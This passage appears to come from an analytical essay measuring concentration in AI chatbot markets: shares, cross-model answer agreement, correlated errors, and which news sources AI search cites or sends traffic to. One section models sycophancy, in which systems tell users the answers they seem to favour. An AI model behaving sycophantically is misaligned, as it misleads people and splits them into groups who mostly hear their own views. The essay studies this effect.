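Changes in share help to separate these causes. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT's share of AI website visits fell from 75.7% in February 2025 to 61.7% in February 2026, while Gemini's rose from 5.7% to 24.4%. At least 18.7% of the market therefore moved between services in a year, though ChatGPT stayed in first place. Nolan reports Apptopia figures for apps that moved in the same direction between January 2025 and January 2026. ChatGPT fell from 69.1% to 45.3%, while Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and Grok from 1.6% to 15.2%.

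In February 2025 ChatGPT had 13 times as many visits as Gemini, and a year later it had 2.5 times as many. Popularity alone would not have produced this change, because if people had chosen chatbots in proportion to their existing shares, the ratio would have stayed at about 13.

Adding random choice, as in Strauss and colleagues' model, doesn't explain the changes in share much better. To bring ChatGPT down to 61.7%, about 23% of visits would have to be spread evenly across seven chatbots. Gemini's share would then have been about 8%, and the other five would have gained as well. But the combined share of all chatbots other than ChatGPT and Gemini fell from 18.6% to 13.9%, so the explanation has to be something specific to Gemini.

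Better models and better placement may both have contributed to Gemini's growth, and their effects are hard to separate. Alphabet's chief executive called the launch of Gemini 3 a "positive driver" of growth, and Google's image generator, Nano Banana, went viral around the same time. Google was also promoting Gemini across its products. The website figures exclude Gemini's use inside Gmail or Search, so placement could have raised them only indirectly, by making people familiar with the name.

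Later figures suggest that a company can gain share without such placement. Between February and October 2026, Gemini's share of website visits hardly changed, but Claude's rose from 3.3% to 11.7%, even though Anthropic has no search engine or phone operating system. The figures for the two months cover slightly different lists of services, but the difference is too small to explain Claude's gain.

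Leadership among open-weight developers has changed even more. Longpre and colleagues found that Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads before late 2022. None of the three was in the top ten for models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The leaders were LM Studio's community, which repackages other developers' models, with 16.4%, and the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 9.6%. Counting only recent models makes turnover more likely, but Google and Meta could have stayed in the top ten by releasing popular new ones.

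It is harder to say how long leading accounts keep their rank. Zhu and Lerman's data cover eight months, which is too short to show it. Pecile and colleagues found that inequality was stable, but that doesn't mean the same accounts stayed on top, because the Gini coefficient would be the same if the ten most popular accounts swapped audiences with ten obscure ones.

Follower counts also make leaders look more secure than they are, because followers accumulate. An account with 100 million followers that loses 1% of them every month still has 89 million after a year. A rival that starts with 10 million and grows by 10% a month has only 31 million by then, even if it now gets far more attention. Monthly chatbot visits don't accumulate, so they are better compared with an account's monthly impressions than with its follower count.

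In longer runs of the simulation, fewer creators went without any exposure, especially when the software ranked all posts by popularity. Posts expired after 36 hours, so a creator's luck probably lasted only as long as the post. When popularity ranking favoured followed accounts, the best-connected creators had the advantage and kept it longer. This suggests that the ranks of accounts should be more stable where feeds rely on who follows whom than where they recommend posts from strangers.

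### What each cause predicts

| Cause | Expected effect on concentration |
|---|---|
| Popularity-based ranking of posts | High for as long as the ranking rule lasts, with frequent changes at the top |
| Follower networks | High, with the same accounts on top for years |
| Training cost | Few leading AI systems, but no prediction about which one leads |
| Brand and habit | A slow decline in the first leader's share as new users choose rivals |
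| Default placement and bundling | Sudden shifts towards companies that control phones, browsers or office software |
| Capability | Changes of share after major releases, and high concentration only if one company stays clearly ahead |

For chatbots, the record since early 2025 fits an explanation based on capability and placement better than one based on popularity alone. ChatGPT's continued lead suggests that brand and habit also matter. If the best models stay close in quality, these causes would probably produce a few large systems with shifting shares. A lasting lead in capability, or one company's control of the main defaults, could reverse the recent fall in concentration.

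Researchers could use the new Siri, with its Gemini-based models, to test how much placement matters, because iPhone owners got it in a software update without having to choose a chatbot. If defaults matter a great deal, iPhone owners should start asking Siri questions that they used to ask ChatGPT, while Android owners' use of ChatGPT changes less. Website visit counts don't include questions to Siri, so researchers would need to track the same people's use of both assistants before and after the update.

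## Allowing for answers that vary by user and agree across systems

If Gemini overtook ChatGPT next month, market shares would change a lot, but people might still get much the same answers. The HHI cannot show this because it assumes that each system gives everyone the same answer and that rival systems give different ones.

### A formula for expected agreement

Suppose that two randomly chosen chatbot users ask the same question. Their expected agreement, A, is the chance that they receive the same answer. It depends on three quantities:

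- H is the chance that both people use the same system. It equals the HHI divided by 10,000, or about 0.31 for the user shares of May 2026.
- w is the chance that one system gives two users the same answer.
- z is the chance that two different systems give the same answer.

The two people use the same system with probability H and then agree with probability w. Otherwise they use different systems, with probability 1 − H, and agree with probability z. Therefore

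A = wH + z(1 − H)

This formula is an illustration, not an established index. Treating a chatbot like a social-media account means setting w = 1 and z = 0, so A equals H.

The same formula can be written as A = z + (w − z)H, so the effect of concentration is proportional to w − z. If answers from different systems agree as often as answers from the same system, H has no effect. The table shows two invented cases.

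| | w = 0.8, z = 0.7 | w = 0.8, z = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Very many small systems (H near 0) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Chatbot users, May 2026 (H = 0.31) | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot sessions, September 2026 (H = 0.66) | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Monopoly (H = 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the first case, a monopoly would raise agreement only from 0.73 to 0.80, and it hardly matters whether we count users or sessions. In the second case, the monopoly and the choice of what to count both matter a lot. The effective number of answers is 1/A. Based on user shares, it is 1.4 in the first case and 2.2 in the second, although the effective number of chatbots is 3.2 in both.

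The formula uses the same w for every system and the same z for every pair. A fuller version would give each system its own w, weighted by the square of its share, and each pair its own z, weighted by twice the product of the two systems' shares. This would also help with products such as the new Siri, whose models are based on Gemini. An analyst could list Siri and Gemini separately and measure how often they agree, instead of deciding in advance whether they count as one system.

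### When are two answers the same?

The best-known study of w and z compares whole texts. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The requests were based on real chatbot conversations. They converted every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and scored the similarity of each pair, with 1 as the maximum. Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Chinese developer Qwen wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

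A similarity of 0.8 does not mean that two answers match 80% of the time, so these scores can't be read as values of w and z. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two responses to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. One metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief could therefore be counted as near-duplicates. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after allowing for this.

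Schaeffer and colleagues also collected metaphors on twelve topics from 15 models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Metaphors from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, and the reported figures imply an average of about 0.65 for metaphors from different models. Metaphors were less alike across models than within one, but these scores still aren't probabilities.

Counting ideas comes closer to what the formula needs. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each of 750 metaphors compared time to. Of the 617 responses that offered a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river. Two random responses from this group would make the same comparison about 73% of the time. Most such pairs come from different models, so z is around 0.7 for this request. But time is one of the narrowest topics in the study. In a separate labelling of ideas, the most common idea accounted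 for 68% of responses about time and 23% of responses about nature.

One-word answers can be compared by counting exact matches, which avoids the problem of judging similarity. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) put 96 requests such as "Name a tree" to 105 models, eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees. In 28 categories a single answer made up at least 80% of responses, and in the median category the top answer made up 58%. When asked to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. Most of the leading answers stayed the same without the instruction to use one word, though the most common painter changed from Picasso to Van Gogh.

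Parikh also scored, in bits, how improbable each model's answers were among those of all the other models. Each extra bit halves the probability. Models from the leading American labs averaged 1.54 bits, which implies that their answers match a random answer from another model at least a third of the time. Over successive releases, the answers of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more similar to other models' answers, so z may be rising, although those of Claude's fifth-generation models became less similar.

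### Agreement on facts and on errors

Multiple-choice tests measure w and z directly, because it is clear whether two answers match. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), 13 models answered each question three times. Depending on the model, all three answers matched on 92.3% to 100% of questions, so w was close to 1.

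For z, the largest study is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). One of its datasets, from Stanford's Helm benchmark, contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. The paper's regression estimates agreement at about 69% for two models of average accuracy from different companies. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimate rises to about 86%.

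Much of this agreement is unsurprising, since accurate models agree whenever they are both right. Kim and colleagues looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another 12,032 questions, most with ten options, pairs of models from a group of 349 on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% by chance.

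Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, regardless of who made them. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. If the most accurate systems also attract the most users, an average over all models will understate z for the answers people receive.

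Concentration affects agreement on correct answers differently from agreement on errors. Suppose that two systems each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and that each always gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10, including 6 on which they give the same wrong answer. The formula then applies separately to each kind of agreement.

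| | w | z | A when H = 0.31 | A under a monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same correct answer | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Any shared answer | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

A monopoly would raise overall agreement by a fifth but double the chance that two users share the same error. Competing systems therefore give some protection against shared mistakes, even when their errors are as correlated as those on Helm. Overall agreement understates this protection because users mostly agree on correct answers.

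A simulation by Kim and colleagues shows how limited the protection can be. They had 20 models rate résumés, then imagined 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each employer had ranked applicants at random. Some applicants may have been poor candidates for any of the jobs, so the difference may not all be error.

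A system can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on 93 legal questions about contracts, asking each question twelve times. A model called Jev gave the same answer every time on 84 questions, but 17 of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet did so on 76 questions, and 6 of those answers were wrong. Jev had the higher w, but more of its users would have shared the same mistakes.

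### Agreement on matters of judgement

Many questions have no correct answer, and on these both w and z tend to be lower. *Cards Against LLMs* (2026) had models choose the funniest card in each round of a party game. Repeated choices by the same model matched 49.5% to 63.3% of the time, and choices by different models matched 21.4% to 44.9%. The midpoints of these ranges give a w of 0.56 and a z of 0.33. With H at 0.31, expected agreement would be 0.40, and a monopoly would raise it to 0.56. Concentration affects agreement more here than on exam questions, where the best models already give mostly the same answers.

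*HEART-Bench* (2026) asked 16 models to choose what a particular person would do, given information about that person's life. Pairs of models agreed on an average of 51.8% of the 673 questions, and the least similar pair agreed on 35.1%. The three Gemini models agreed with one another on 65% to 78% of the questions. A single z for the whole market would therefore understate agreement between products from the same family.

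In some tasks, models also agree with each other more than people do. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measured agreement above a baseline, which it calls excess agreement. GPT-5.4 scored 0.203 with Claude Opus 5, a rival company's model, about three quarters of the 0.272 it scored with itself. Two different human readers scored 0.040. Replacing one of these models with the other would therefore add much less variety than replacing one reader with another.

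The value of w can vary between models for the same question. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models answered vaccine questions on behalf of imagined survey respondents. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored about 0.97 on one question, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60. These runs used a setting that limits randomness, so ordinary chatbot answers may vary more.

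On contested subjects, it also matters which views the systems share. The formula alone does not show this. On climate change, for example, A would be the same whether every system recommended solar power or every system recommended nuclear power. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, asked 29 models for the best solutions to climate change, using 64 wordings and 50 repetitions of each, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics. They compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, to see which topics gained or lost prominence. They report that specialised models can help to preserve a broader range of solutions.

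### How much agreement is too much?

Saying that AI systems agree too much requires some idea of how much they should agree. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the verdict depends on which baseline, models and questions the analyst chooses.

The baseline for agreement between two models depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. Suppose that each model answers half of a test correctly. If each had an independent 50% chance on every question, they would both be right or both be wrong 50% of the time. But suppose that half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of success for each model, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Even if the models have nothing else in common and don't influence each other, their results will match 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the time. An analyst who used the 50% baseline would report 32 percentage points of excess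 agreement, all of it due to the variation in difficulty.

Jo and colleagues applied this idea to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Once they allowed for question difficulty, the excess correlation between models shrank substantially, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

This is not conclusive, because the estimate of difficulty comes from the models' own answers. If every model has learned the same misconception, the questions it affects will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on Helm, the excess correlation almost disappeared, even though those models probably share training data and designs. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that they cannot tell from the Helm data whether excess agreement is absent or hidden. The Hugging Face data give clearer evidence of dependence,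 because the models cluster more closely by developer and family than by differences in subject knowledge.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They recommend choosing baselines on theoretical grounds, reporting results for several, and investigating any differences between the results.

Human answers can also serve as a baseline. Parikh found that the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models' preference for that metaphor may partly reflect human habits. Neither they nor Jiang and colleagues had comparable human responses to test this.

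Expected agreement only describes how often two users receive the same answer, so it doesn't need a baseline. Two people who receive the same wrong advice about a medicine are both misinformed, whether the systems agreed because the question was difficult or because they had similar training. Explaining the agreement or calling it excessive does require a baseline.

The choice of models and questions still affects A. Exam questions, metaphors and a card game are not a representative sample of what people ask chatbots. Most of these studies also give each model equal weight, including models that few people use. A better estimate would take questions from real conversations and weight the systems by how much people use them. It would also measure answers and citations separately, because two systems could give the same answer while citing different news outlets.

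### Personalised answers

These experiments probably overstate w for real users, who word their questions differently and may have long histories with a chatbot. Parikh, for example, started a new conversation for every question. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, just paraphrasing the prompt lowered GPT-5.4's agreement with itself from 0.272 to 0.248. Schaeffer and colleagues found a larger effect of wording when they asked models for unexpected metaphors. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify.

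Personalisation could reduce agreement further. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, explored this with a mathematical model of writing style. In one version, every author uses the same unchanging AI system. Each author's style ends up as

(1 − λ) × own preferred style + λ × the system's style

where λ is the pressure to conform. If λ is 0.8, a fifth of each author's preferred style survives, and if it is 1, everyone writes alike. When each author instead has a system that learns from their own writing, different styles can persist, because the system also moves towards the author. These results come from theory and simulation, and they concern style, not facts or opinions.

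Personalisation can also take the form of sycophancy, in which a system gives people the answers they seem to want. Suppose users split evenly on a yes-or-no political question, and every system gives users the answer they favour 80% of the time. Two users on the same side receive the same answer with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. For users on opposite sides, the probability is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. The average is 0.50 whether the two people use the same system or different ones, so w equals z and market concentration has no effect on expected agreement.

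A value of 0.50 here combines two groups who mostly hear their own views, though it could be mistaken for healthy variety. Pooling the timelines of left-leaning and right-leaning accounts on X caused the same problem. Analysts should therefore calculate A within political groups as well as across them. For chatbots, researchers could adapt the test accounts used to study X's feed. They could give otherwise identical accounts different political histories, ask each system the same questions repeatedly, and compare the answers within and between groups.

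### Similar wording, different ideas

Even when AI systems give similar answers, people may use them in different ways. Burtch (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, 2026) looked for such differences in 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest site, between 2019 and mid-2026. Programmers often set a "seed", a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Almost any number will do, but 42 is popular because of a joke in a Douglas Adams novel. Among programs with a seed, the share using 42 rose from roughly 42% in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to 92% in May 2026.

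Burtch then compared programs within each contest using one measure of the literal code, such as variable names, and an embedding intended to capture the approach to the problem. The average distance between programs in literal code fell by 0.0017 a month relative to the earlier trend, which adds up to about 0.07 over three and a half years, from a starting level of 0.78. The average distance in approach did not change significantly.

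However, contests with more signs of AI-written code also had somewhat more similar approaches, though the association was about half as strong as it was for literal code. Kaggle also rewards people for beating their rivals, which gives them a reason to try a different approach.

Burtch attributes this to people keeping control of some choices and leaving the rest to the AI. A competitor may specify the algorithm but let the AI name the variables, so only the names converge. Similarly, if someone had a chatbot polish an argument they had already worked out, the result might resemble other people's writing in style but not in the views it expresses. If they asked the chatbot what position to take, they would be delegating the idea as well, and agreement between systems would matter much more.

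## Measuring which sources AI answers make visible

An AI system that searches the web cites some sites in its answers and leaves out others, much as a social media feed shows only some accounts. Thousands of sites compete for these citations, so there are enough units to apply the measures that failed on seven chatbots.

### News outlets and their owners

In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Peter Carragher and Kathleen Carley compared the outlets that AI systems cite with the outlets people visit. They used Wikipedia and Wikidata to identify the owners of 9,761 news sites and took traffic estimates from Similarweb. Their owner labels matched an independent American directory for 73.5% of the sites that appeared in both. Wikipedia was often out of date about recent sales, and agreement rose to 93.6% when the previous owner also counted as a match.

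They calculated the HHI by outlet and again by owner, with outlets that share an owner counted as one source. In the median country of 77, the HHI of traffic was 1.30 times as high by owner as by outlet.

The citation counts came from Ahrefs, a search-marketing company that records which sites five AI systems cite when they answer questions from Google's "People Also Ask" lists. For each country, Carragher and Carley divided the HHI of citations by the HHI of traffic to the same outlets. The table gives the median ratios.

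| AI system | Ratio by outlet | Ratio by owner | Countries with a ratio above 1, by outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 | 65 of 76 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 | 59 of 76 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 | 60 of 76 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 | 61 of 76 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 | 51 of 76 |

If a country's traffic were equivalent to ten equal-sized outlets, a ratio of 2.08 would mean Gemini's citations were equivalent to fewer than five. The ratios by owner are less certain because only 1,653 of the 4,584 cited outlets had an owner label.

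Ahrefs does not publish its questions, which are mostly in English and weighted towards the United States. English-language outlets received 61.9% of the citations but only 40.1% of the traffic. The emphasis on English can't fully explain the concentration, because citations were still 1.51 times as concentrated as traffic when Carragher and Carley included only English-language outlets. They also found ratios of 1.60 to 1.76 by outlet in data from AI Search Arena, where people ask their own questions and compare two systems' answers. But that check covered only 13 to 31 countries, depending on the system, and the estimates were imprecise.

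Some of the gap may arise because AI answers cite only a few sources. If people divide their visits equally among ten outlets, the HHI is 1,000. If an AI system always cites the same three of those outlets, the HHI of its citations is 3,333, even if it would rank the other seven almost as highly. Carragher and Carley acknowledge that citing few sources may make some extra concentration unavoidable.

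### Similar rankings across systems

AI systems tend to cite popular outlets more often, but citations follow traffic only loosely. The most-cited outlet was also the most-visited in only 21 of 76 countries. The median rank correlation was 0.51 between one system's citations and traffic, and 0.65 between two systems' citations.

Two systems would agree to some extent even if they had nothing in common except a preference for popular outlets. To estimate how much, Carragher and Carley assumed that whatever else affects one system's choices is unrelated to what affects the other's. The expected correlation between the systems is then the product of their correlations with traffic:

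0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 0.26

The observed correlation of 0.65 is much higher than the 0.26 that traffic explains, so the systems probably share something besides a preference for popular outlets. Removing the part explained by traffic leaves a correlation of (0.65 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26), or about 0.53.

This doesn't show what the systems share. They may use similar search indexes or favour the same kinds of page. Ahrefs also draws its questions for all five from the same source, so an outlet that covers the subjects of those questions well could do well in all five. If the traffic estimates are inaccurate, both correlations with traffic are too low, which makes 0.26 too low.

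Two systems can also rank outlets similarly while giving the top outlets very different shares of citations. A rank correlation can miss this difference because it gives a small local paper as much weight as Reuters. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined 32,865 news citations from AI Search Arena. Reuters received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models but only 1.5% of those from Perplexity's. Yang compared the systems with cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two systems cite outlets in the same proportions and depends mostly on the outlets with the most citations. Models from the same company scored 0.82 to 0.99, and models from different companies scored 0.11 to 0.58.

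### A merger and a change in search

To give a sense of scale, Carragher and Carley use Paramount Skydance's acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery on 6 October 2026, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner. When owners with shares of a% and b% merge, the HHI rises by 2ab, so a merger of owners with 15% and 10% would add 300 points. Combining the Paramount and Warner outlets raises the HHI of American news traffic by 9.9%.

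They then imagined that all traffic from ordinary search results passed through Google AI Overviews and that outlets received it in proportion to their citations there. Concentration in the United States would rise by 33.3%, about 3.4 times the effect of the merger, and in the median country it would rise by 26.3%.

The scenario assumes that visits follow citations, which nobody has established. Carragher and Carley cite an estimate that people click about one AI citation in twenty. If most search visits disappeared instead of moving to the cited outlets, concentration would depend mainly on which outlets still had visitors from other routes, such as bookmarks and newsletters. Google also turns AI Overviews off for some news queries. But AI Overviews already appear on many searches, so current traffic may already include part of the change. The 33.3% figure is better read as a measure of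 how far AI Overview citations differ from search traffic than as a forecast.

The scenario also differs from the merger in that it doesn't change who owns the newsrooms. Readers shift towards the outlets that Google cites, but every newsroom keeps its owner. After the merger, one company can set policy for both CBS News and CNN.

### State media and the language of the question

Carragher and Carley also tested whether AI systems favour state-controlled news. They found no such preference in the Ahrefs data, where most questions are in English. About 40% of the questions in AI Search Arena are in other languages, so the researchers could select questions that people had asked in their country's national language and look at citations to that country's outlets.

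This left 2,961 citations in 16 countries. State-controlled outlets received 1.01 times as many citations as their share of traffic would predict, while commercial outlets with similar traffic received only 0.61 times as many as predicted. The systems therefore cited state media 1.65 times as often as comparable commercial outlets. This gap arose because the systems cited large commercial outlets less than their traffic would predict, not because they over-cited state media.

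More than half of these citations came from Russia and China. Chinese state outlets received 1.37 times the expected number of citations, while Russian state outlets received 0.78 times the expected number. Russian commercial outlets had an even lower ratio, 0.64. The other countries had too few state-media citations for a reliable estimate. Romania's ratio, for example, was above 25 but was based on four citations.

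State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of the citations to a country's outlets when people asked in the national language and 6.0% when they asked in English. Russian questions produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as English ones did, and Chinese questions produced 2.5 times as many to Chinese state media. But people who write in Russian may ask about different subjects than people who write in English. Asking the systems the same questions in both languages would separate the effect of language from the effect of subject.

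### Clicks from ChatGPT and Google

A citation makes a site visible, but most people who see one don't open it. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked referrals, which are visits from ChatGPT or Google to other sites, in browsing records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. ChatGPT produced at least one referral in 5.4% of 409,133 sessions, while Google did in 31.1% of 61.7 million queries. A ChatGPT session can include several questions, so the gap per question is probably wider. Nearly three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded referral from it over the ten months.

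For concentration, Shi and colleagues used a normalised HHI, with shares written as fractions and n as the number of sites visited:

normalised HHI = (HHI − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

This subtracts the lowest HHI that n sites can have, so it equals 0 when all the sites have equal shares and approaches 1 when one site dominates. With all households' referrals combined, it was 0.0055 for ChatGPT and 0.0191 for Google, 3.47 times as high. The effective number of sites was about 180 for ChatGPT and 52 for Google. Reddit, Amazon and TikTok received a larger share of Google's referrals than of ChatGPT's, while the reverse was true of academic, reference and software sites. Google's concentration was higher for every set of sites that Shi and colleagues tried, at 1.87 to 4.86 times ChatGPT's.

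The difference disappeared or reversed when Shi and colleagues calculated the index for each household's referrals in a given week and averaged the results.

| Minimum referrals from each service that week | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.070 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.107 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 0.130 | 0.077 |

The likely explanation is that households use ChatGPT to reach different specialist sites, such as a code library for a programmer and a medical journal for a nurse. Combining their clicks then lowers the measured concentration. Pooling people's timelines on X can have the same effect.

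However, the normalised index is less suitable for households than for the combined total. Shi and colleagues' household figures measure how evenly people divided their clicks, but not how many sites they saw. Like the Gini coefficient, the index is 0 for any equal split, whether between two sites or among twenty. It is also undefined when all the clicks go to one site, so they had to leave out the most concentrated cases.

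Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, studied data from 308 American Chrome users and also found that combined traffic was less concentrated after a chatbot query than after a search.

### Why the findings point in different directions

AI citations are more concentrated than traffic, but ChatGPT's referrals are less concentrated than Google's. Two more studies help explain why these results seem to conflict. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares six AI search systems with Google and Bing, using 55,936 queries. *LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) uses estimates of the traffic that five AI platforms and ordinary search sent to 8,082 news and media sites.

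| Study | What it counts | Sites included | Compared with | AI is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Carley | Citations | News | Traffic | More concentrated |
| Zhou and colleagues | Referrals | News and media | Search referrals | More concentrated |
| Zhang and colleagues | Citations | All | Search results | Slightly less concentrated |
| Shi and colleagues | Referrals | All | Google referrals | Less concentrated |
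| Gholami and colleagues | Visits after a query | All | Visits after a search | Less concentrated |

Which sites a study counts explains the pattern better than whether it measures citations or referrals. Google sends many people to a few giant sites such as Reddit and Amazon, which raises its concentration when a study counts all sites. A study of news leaves those sites out. Among the sites in Zhou and colleagues' data, the HHI was 57 for ordinary search, compared with 166 for Grok and 475 for Perplexity. Five studies with different methods can't confirm this explanation, but a researcher could test it by using one set of referral data to calculate concentration for all sites and for news sites alone.

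Publishers also affect which news sites AI answers make visible, because they can block AI platforms from fetching their pages. By the end of 2025, 3,224 of the sites had blocked at least one platform, and the largest and most reliable publishers were the most likely to do so. Zhou and colleagues estimate that blocking Perplexity cut a site's referrals from it by 46–48%. Most of the displaced traffic went to other sites of a similar size. Because large publishers block most often, blocking tends to concentrate referrals among the large publishers that don't block.

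AI systems also read pages that they do not cite. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) found that Perplexity's Sonar model visited about ten relevant pages per question but cited only three or four. Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92% of its answers. A site can therefore influence an answer without appearing in any count of citations or clicks.

Total traffic can become more concentrated even if AI referrals are widely spread. Suppose a big site gets 50 direct visits and search sends one visit to each of 50 small sites. The big site has half the traffic. If an AI system replaces 40 of the searches and sends four visits, each to a different small site, the AI referrals are evenly spread, but the big site now has 50 of 64 visits, or 78%.

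There is some evidence of such a shift. The UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which people's total browsing barely changed after they began using AI chatbots. Their traffic to the top 500 sites did not decline significantly, but traffic to the mostly small sites that had made up the bottom quarter fell by 41.8%.

### How to repeat the measurement

1. Choose the event. Pages read, citations, clicks and total visits answer different questions, and only the company that runs a system can usually see everything it reads. Record answers without citations too, since leaving them out makes the system look like a better source of visibility than it is.

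2. Choose the questions and the sites. Use questions that people really ask, in every language of interest, and apply the same list of sites to the AI system and to whatever it is compared with. News was only 9% of the citations in Yang's data, so a finding about news may not hold for health or shopping.

3. Ask each question several times. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, repeated 32 German-language consumer questions up to ten times on four AI search systems. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sources that two answers share by the number of distinct sources in both. Within 24 hours, the average for each product category was between 0.32 and 0.43. This is less unstable than it sounds, because two lists of equal length with a Jaccard index of 0.35 have about half of their sources in common.

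4. Decide what counts as one source. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports concentration by host domain, which is simple to extract from a link. Grouping by owner requires up-to-date ownership records and a rule for joint ownership. Carragher and Carley divided a jointly owned outlet's traffic equally among its owners.

5. Calculate the HHI for each system before averaging. Pooling the citations of systems that favour different outlets understates how concentrated each system is. The pooled figure does suit a person who uses all the systems equally, and it shows that consulting a second system can broaden what someone sees.

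6. Be equally careful when pooling for the Gini coefficient, which can move the other way. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found coefficients from 0.49 for Copilot to 0.65 for ChatGPT, but 0.68 for four systems together. Pooling also gives more weight to systems that cite more. In that study ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 sources per answer and Gemini 7.3, so ChatGPT would have twice Gemini's weight even if people used them equally.

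7. Report the leading shares alongside any index. In Yang's data, the top 20 outlets had 67.3% of OpenAI's news citations, 31.9% of Google's and 28.5% of Perplexity's. Yet Perplexity's Gini coefficient was higher than Google's (0.77 against 0.69), because it cited many more outlets once or twice. The published shares imply an HHI of about 800 for OpenAI and no more than about 125 for either of the others.

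8. Allow for small samples. If N independent citations come from a distribution with a true HHI of H, the measured HHI will on average be H + (10,000 − H) / N. A true value of 1,000 becomes 1,090 with 100 citations and 1,450 with 20. Small samples tend to lower the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every site in the sample has one citation. Zhang and colleagues suspect that low citation counts partly explain the low coefficients they found for Gemini and Grok.

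9. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions. Citations within one answer are related, and so are repeated answers to the same question. Ten answers to each of 100 questions provide much less evidence about what a system usually cites than answers to 1,000 different questions.

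## Weighing exposures by their effect on belief

Exposure counts are a poor measure of influence because they weight a half-second glimpse of a tweet the same as an answer that someone asked for and read.

Weighting exposures by time would help a little. In an experiment on X reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day and had the feed open for 44 minutes, or about 17 seconds per post. In the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), political conversations with AI lasted a median of 14 minutes, the time taken by about 50 posts. But those posts may cover 50 subjects, while the conversation stays on one, and neither figure measures whether anyone changed their mind.

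### Reach, frequency and effect

A simple estimate of a source's influence multiplies three quantities:

influence = reach × exposures per person reached × change in belief per exposure

If a source reaches 20% of adults five times each, and each exposure shifts their belief by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, the average shift across all adults is 0.2 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.1 points.

Reach is the best known of the three because surveys and traffic panels measure it. Frequency is known for chatbot use overall but seldom for a single subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.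 At those rates, somebody who had ten conversations a week would have about 0.4 conversations about elections in eight weeks. Few users are close to this average because interest in politics varies so much.

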